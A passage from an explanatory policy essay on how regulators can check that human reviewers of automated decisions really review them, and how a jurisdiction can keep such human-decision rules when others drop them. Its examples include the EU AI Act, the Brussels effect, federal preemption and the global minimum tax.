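The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest thing to check. ProPublica, an American news outlet, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a minimum time would catch the worst cases. A firm could evade it by leaving files open on the screen while the reviewer did something else. Averages are also easy to manipulate. A reviewer could spend five seconds on each of ninety files and still average a minute across a hundred by spending about nine minutes on each of the other ten.

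A limit on cases per person, like the minimum crew that a flag state sets for a ship, is harder to fake. Edwards similarly proposed that directors be required to consult the regulator before taking on more than about five trading companies or 30 that merely held assets. A firm could still spread the cases among a larger number of cheap nominees.

A reviewer must also have the *power to overrule* the software. A contract can easily grant this power, and Sark's directors had full legal authority over their companies. A regulator would learn more from how a firm treats reviewers who use that power. A firm might require reviewers to give written reasons only when they disagree with the software, or pay them bonuses for speed. If it hires reviewers through a contractor, the contractor may discourage disagreement to keep the firm's business, without anyone putting this in writing.

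*Access to the evidence* means that the reviewer sees the facts behind a recommendation, not just a score. Edwards wanted directors to know who owned the company, what it did and what its finances were. Since 2016, American law has applied this idea to some software that advises health professionals, exempting it from regulation as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. This condition is better than merely requiring a human in the loop, but it does not ensure that the professional checks the advice. A firm could also comply by giving the reviewer 400 pages and a summary written by the same software, and the reviewer would probably read only the summary.

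The *rate of reversal*, the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes, is an unreliable test of human review, though it looks like the most direct one. A reviewer who has changed none of 10,000 recommendations is probably not reviewing them, but a low rate may also mean that the software is good. A high rate proves little. If the software makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, a perfect reviewer would reverse those 200, a rate of 2%. A reviewer who reversed 200 decisions at random would have the same rate, but would correct only about four mistakes and spoil about 196 good decisions. A firm could also meet a target rate by telling its reviewers to change a few unimportant cases each day.

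Real reviewers can be almost this bad. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who get an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so some people add something the software lacks.

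A regulator could avoid the problem by copying Dratsch's method and planting cases with known mistakes among the real ones. This measures how many errors a reviewer catches, which none of the other tests does. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The method works only if neither the firm nor its reviewers can recognise the planted cases, so the regulator would have to write realistic ones and keep replacing them.

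All these tests work only if the regulator wants to know the answer. A jurisdiction that attracts firms by being lenient has little reason to look, especially if most of the people affected live elsewhere. An outside body would also have to check the regulator, as the OECD does each year with tax havens' substance laws.

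## How can a jurisdiction keep its rule when others drop theirs?

A government that wants to keep a human-decision requirement can protect it in four ways. It can apply the rule to every firm that serves its people, refuse to recognise foreign companies or decisions that lack a human, agree on a shared minimum standard with other governments, or offer firms something that makes the rule worth accepting.

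### Applying the rule to everyone who serves the market

The European Union's AI Act binds firms according to where they sell an AI system or where someone uses its results. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out Article 2, under which the act covers:

- *providers*, the firms that develop AI systems, if they put them on the EU market, wherever the firms are based;
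- *deployers*, the firms that use AI systems in their work, if they are in the EU;
- providers and deployers outside the EU, if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

An Indian company that ranks job applicants for an employer in Paris must therefore comply even if its software and staff stay in India. But the output is not always used where the affected person lives. If a company in Houston uses software to reject a Parisian who applied for a job there, it uses the output in Texas. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists the meaning of "used" among the open questions.

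The act's main rule on human oversight, Article 14, applies to *high-risk* systems, which include those that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or help judges. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
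- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output;
- stop the system.

This falls short of requiring a human to decide. Article 14 requires that people be able to overrule the software, and Article 26 tells deployers to assign competent people to oversee it, but neither requires those people to look at every decision. The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the EU or a member state can lift this requirement for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate.

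None of these oversight duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted one part of its digital omnibus, which postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as the most important practical change.

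The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Loring and Ramsden accept this explanation but add that there was political pressure to help European firms compete with less regulated American and Chinese ones. A government that fears falling behind can postpone a rule of this kind even though firms can't escape it by moving.

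The approach also has a drawback for the people it protects, because some firms will serve them late or not at all. Meta launched its Threads app in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but delayed its EU launch until December, citing the complexity of European rules.

It is difficult to enforce a rule against a firm with no local assets to seize. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands each fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million or more for collecting pictures of their residents. The company had no office in Europe and denied that European law applied to it, so the regulators had little hope of collecting the money. To reduce this problem, the AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU.

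Firms may also look for gaps in the definitions. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, predict that some will add a human "veneer", so that the software only gives advice that a person could ignore, and then argue that the software is not autonomous enough to count as an AI system. The argument looks weak, because the act's definition expressly includes software that produces recommendations. Yew and colleagues base most of their predictions on how firms avoided other laws, since there has been little time to see how firms respond to this one.

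### When does a strict rule spread?

A strict rule in a large market can change what firms do elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than other American states. Carmakers that wanted Californian customers had to meet those limits, and once they had developed cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an essay that grew out of Vogel's work, reports that virtually all scholars who have examined the question dispute the popular belief that global competition produces a race to the bottom. The evidence that trade raises standards is more mixed. It is fairly good for car emissions but less convincing in broader statistical studies of environmental policy.

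The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies around the world follow EU rules that do not bind them outside Europe. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) builds on Bradford's work. It says the effect is more likely when the market is large, the rule is stricter than others, and the government can enforce it. It is also more likely when customers are unlikely to go elsewhere and running a separate version for each market is expensive. Companies that have adopted the strict rule everywhere may then lobby their own governments to impose it on their local rivals.

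For laws that require a human decision-maker, the cost of running separate versions matters most. Suppose a firm makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, 100,000 of them in Europe, and would pay $500,000 a year to maintain a separate European version. If Europe requires a human review that costs $40, extending it to the other 900,000 decisions would cost $36 million, so the firm will run two versions. Even the ten-second review from the previous section, at 67 cents, would cost about $600,000 to extend. The firm would apply the European rule everywhere only if each review cost less than about 56 cents.

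Once a company has built a stop button or a screen that explains the software's output, keeping it in products sold outside Europe costs almost nothing. The design duties in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act could therefore spread well beyond Europe without the people needed to use those features. Siegmann and Anderljung, writing about a draft of the act, expected its rules to spread more where firms would have to change a product early in its development than where they could just alter its interface. They thought medical devices were likely to follow EU rules worldwide but credit scoring was not, because lenders already adapt their scoring to each country.

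Privacy law offers some evidence on how often firms run separate versions for different jurisdictions. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 globally popular websites from each of ten countries. On average, the sites connected to 50.5% fewer trackers when opened from Germany or Spain than from outside the EU. About 28% showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, which suggests a moderate Brussels effect. But of the 72 sites that showed one in exactly two countries, 68 did so in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues call this pattern a "Brussels shield", because European law mainly protects Europeans. Their data can't prove that the law caused the differences, though it is hard to think of another reason so many sites would pick those two countries.

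Governments have also been slow to copy the AI Act. Loring and Ramsden report that Canada's AI bill died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025 and that Britain had no AI bill in March 2026. Colorado abandoned the parts of its law that most resembled the AI Act. It may be too early to judge, because companies that do not yet have to comply with the Act's high-risk rules have little reason to want their rivals bound by them.

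A government that only wants to keep its own rule has to enforce it just for customers in its jurisdiction. If a lender employs human reviewers for its French customers but none for its Brazilian ones, France has still kept its rule.

### Refusing to recognise a company or a decision

A rule about who may manage a company is harder to impose on every company that does business in a market, because courts usually apply the law of the place where a company is registered to its internal affairs. California has tried to apply some of its company law to unlisted companies registered elsewhere that do most of their business in California and have mostly Californian shareholders. In 2005 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply that law in a dispute over a Delaware company, so the outcome can depend on which court hears the case first.

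A state such as Ohio can keep its rule when other states drop theirs by requiring every company that does business there to name a human manager for its local operations. A company has no general constitutional right to do local business in another state. In 2023 the Supreme Court also upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, which applied equally to Californian farmers, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork Californians ate. Ohio's requirement would stand a good chance in court if it applied to Ohio's own companies too.

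A state can't, however, close its courts to a company just for failing to register if the company's only business there is interstate trade. Many states also have laws against turning away a limited liability company because its home state's law differs from theirs. Ohio's legislature would have to make sure no such law blocked its rule.

Suppose Ohio required out-of-state companies to name a human when they register, and one of Delaware's proposed AI-managed companies sold goods to Ohio shops from a local warehouse without doing so. The usual penalty for doing business without registering is that the company can't sue in the state's courts until it registers, though its contracts remain valid and others can still sue it. If the shops owed the company $200,000, it might be unable to collect the money there. This penalty works better than declaring that the company doesn't exist, which would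 leave anyone it had injured with nobody to sue.

EU members have less freedom to refuse each other's companies. After the *Centros* ruling, Germany could not turn away an AI-managed company from Estonia just because German law required a human director. It would have to show that the refusal was necessary for an important public purpose, and the European Court of Justice has been sceptical of such arguments.

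Germany can be much stricter with companies from outside the EU. Its courts generally look at where a company is really run. In 2021, after Britain had left the EU, a court in Munich refused to treat a British company run from Germany as a separate legal person with limited liability. An Argentine automated company run from Germany could be treated the same way, leaving its owners personally liable for its debts. But a 1954 treaty between Germany and the United States provides for each country to recognise the other's companies, so a Delaware company would probably be safe. A country's ability to refuse recognition therefore depends partly on its existing treaties.

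The threat of personal liability works only if there is an owner to hold liable. The memberless company that Bayern described has no such owner, although a court could still seize its property. A company could also trade through a local firm whose human director followed the software's instructions, which would again be nominal compliance.

Governments can refuse to recognise decisions made abroad, as well as the companies that make them. EU members must generally honour prescriptions from each other's doctors, but the EU directive defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession. If Estonia let software prescribe, German pharmacies would probably not have to accept the prescriptions, so Estonia would struggle to become Europe's supplier of automated prescriptions. A definition like this keeps countries from losing control of their rule, as American states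 lost control of interest rates to South Dakota. It fails if a country can register software as a member of the profession.

### A floor or a ceiling?

A minimum standard that applies to every jurisdiction removes the reward for being the first to drop a rule. In a federation, states can still set stricter rules. For example, the American federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and about thirty states require more.

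*Federal preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state rules and set a national standard, or preempt them and put nothing in their place. In the East and West example, a federal floor would keep each state at $5 million. If Congress instead forbade states to require a human reviewer, each would get $2 million, the same as after a race, even if no firm moved.

A state's ability to keep its own rule can depend on federal permission, as California's car standards show. Federal law generally stops states from setting their own emission limits for new cars, but it lets California apply for a waiver. Other states can then copy California's standards. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked several of these waivers, and California sued. California could therefore lose the power to produce the California effect, which is named after it.

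Article 2 of the AI Act lets member states keep or introduce rules on AI at work that protect employees better than the act does. For most other purposes, the act is meant to make the rules uniform, so member states have less room to add their own requirements.

In the United States, the White House has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. Loring and Ramsden report that the order also tied federal broadband funding to states' AI policies and told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to issue guidance that could undermine state rules against bias. The Heinrich Böll Foundation notes that the order set clear timelines for attacking state laws but no deadline for a national framework to replace them.

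The order repealed no state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption attempt since the order. The group is right that a president can't erase a state law by order. An agency can displace one only if Congress has given it the power. But a state that depends on federal broadband money may decide that its AI law isn't worth defending.

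Congress has been more reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year ban, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have covered state laws on AI *development*, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Laws such as California's SB 1120 concern how insurers *use* software, so they might have survived, though companies would have had good reason to argue in court that the ban covered these laws too.

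By early December 2026 Congress had neither set a federal minimum standard nor generally preempted state laws. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI would override stronger state laws. States can therefore keep their human-decision requirements for now, but no federal law stops a neighbouring state from dropping its own.

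### The global minimum tax without the United States

No legislature can impose a minimum standard on every country, so a worldwide minimum needs another way to deal with governments that don't adopt it. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. Under the agreement, if a company pays less than that, several governments in turn get the chance to collect the difference.

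Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a tax haven that charges 5%. Ignoring some deductions, it pays €5 million, which is €10 million short of the 15% minimum. The haven can collect the €10 million itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can share it. The company pays €15 million in every case, so the haven attracts no business by leaving the €10 million to other countries. Many low-tax places, including Ireland, Bermuda and the United Arab Emirates, introduced 15% taxes for large multinationals.

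The United States tested this design. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on companies and investors from countries that used the agreement to tax American groups. In June the other G7 members agreed to seek an exemption for American multinationals, and Congress dropped the tax. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. Foreign governments may no longer collect the shortfall from an American group's subsidiaries in their countries, but they can still charge 15% on profits the group earns there.

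The minimum tax has therefore survived, but with a large exception for American groups. A French group still gains nothing from a tax haven that charges 5%. An American group might gain if a haven repealed its 15% tax, because only the United States could then collect more. The US minimum tax is lower and averages profits across countries. So far the main havens have kept their new taxes, but they now have less reason to do so.

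A minimum standard for human review would be harder to enforce than a minimum tax. If a haven doesn't tax a profit, France can collect the money later. If another country doesn't require a human to review a decision, France can't add the review afterwards, but it can refuse to let the decision affect people in France. An agreement would therefore have to rely on each country's control of its own market, as ship safety rules rely on port state control. The American exemption from the minimum tax also suggests that a large country outside the agreement could win special treatment for its companies by threatening to retaliate.

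### Paying firms to accept the rule

A jurisdiction can also let others drop the rule and try to offer firms enough to justify the extra cost of staying. Paying them cash is a poor way to do this. In the East and West example, once East drops the rule, a firm in West gains $15 per decision by moving there, because it saves $40 and spends $25. To keep all 500,000 decisions, West would have to pay firms $7.5 million a year. It would collect $5 million in fees, but its residents would still suffer $1.5 million of harm from East's decisions, leaving West with −$4 million. West would do better to let the firms go, which would leave it with −$3 million.

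To keep its rule, West needs to offer something that firms value more than it costs to provide. If a trusted commercial court cost West $1 million a year and firms would give up $15 per decision to keep using it, West would get $2.5 million, slightly more than the $2 million it would get by also dropping the rule.

Delaware's court works this way. But even with a very good court, the state's leaders did not feel secure once Texas and Nevada began to attract its companies.

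A state could also reward firms by protecting them from lawsuits. Loring and Ramsden note that some state laws, including Texas's, offer a *safe harbour*, a legal defence for firms that follow a recognised standard for managing AI risks. A state could offer one to firms whose reviewers catch enough planted errors, and insurers might then charge those firms less. The defence would cost the state little, but some residents harmed by wrong decisions would lose their right to compensation.

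The EU helps firms comply with its AI rules through regulatory sandboxes, which member states must set up. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) explains that, unlike Utah's, these sandboxes generally can't relax the rules. Member states hope the help will make them attractive places to start an AI business. Ahern doubts that this will be enough, because a firm that completes the programme gets no presumption that its system complies. There is also a risk that firms will choose whichever country interprets the act most generously, so member states would compete with each other despite sharing a common rule.

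Access to customers is probably the strongest inducement for companies to follow the rule, and a government is often a large customer. A public health service, for example, could choose to buy diagnostic software only from companies that provide a qualified reviewer. The government would pay any extra that suppliers charge, and the requirement would protect only people who use government services.

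A fixed reward for keeping a human decision-maker becomes less effective if software gets cheaper, because firms then save more by dropping the human. Firms may also take the reward and hire the cheapest person who qualifies, as companies in Madeira did.

### Do these methods protect people or incumbents?

Critics object that all this shields established firms and professions from better competitors, and the cost of compliance supports their objection. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 to bring one AI system into line with the AI Act. That is €0.40 per decision for a firm that makes 1,000,000 decisions, but €40 per decision for a new firm that makes 10,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one company's spending on compliance becomes a barrier to its competitors, which also gives large companies a reason to want the rule copied elsewhere.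 The EU has responded by extending some of the act's concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

Foreign firms may suffer most. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) warns that European AI rules could shut out Guatemalan businesses, and calls the spread of such rules a form of regulatory imperialism. Guatemalans have no vote in the EU. But a government that could not set conditions for decisions about its own residents would have to accept whatever the most permissive country allowed, and its residents would have no vote there either.

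Trade law tests for disguised protectionism. Antigua, which hosted many gambling websites, went to the World Trade Organization to challenge American bans on online betting. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that a country may restrict trade to protect public morals, but they ruled against the United States because it had not shown that it applied the bans equally to American companies that took bets on horse races. A country that required a human reviewer for foreign medical software but not for its own hospitals' software would be open to the same complaint.

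Equal treatment answers only part of the objection, because a rule that binds everyone can still keep out a better service. Suppose doctors make mistakes in 3% of prescription renewals and software working alone makes them in 2%. In a state with 100,000 renewals a year, requiring doctors would cause 1,000 extra mistakes. Voters might accept that to have someone accountable for each decision, but the doctors who earn the fees should not be the only people arguing for the rule.

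The objection is strongest against reserved professions, because the reservation gives their members an income to defend. It is weakest against a right to human review on request, which lets people use the software and still question the result. An expiry date, like the one Kentucky set for its rule on self-driving trucks, also helps, because supporters of the requirement have to argue for it again once there is more evidence.
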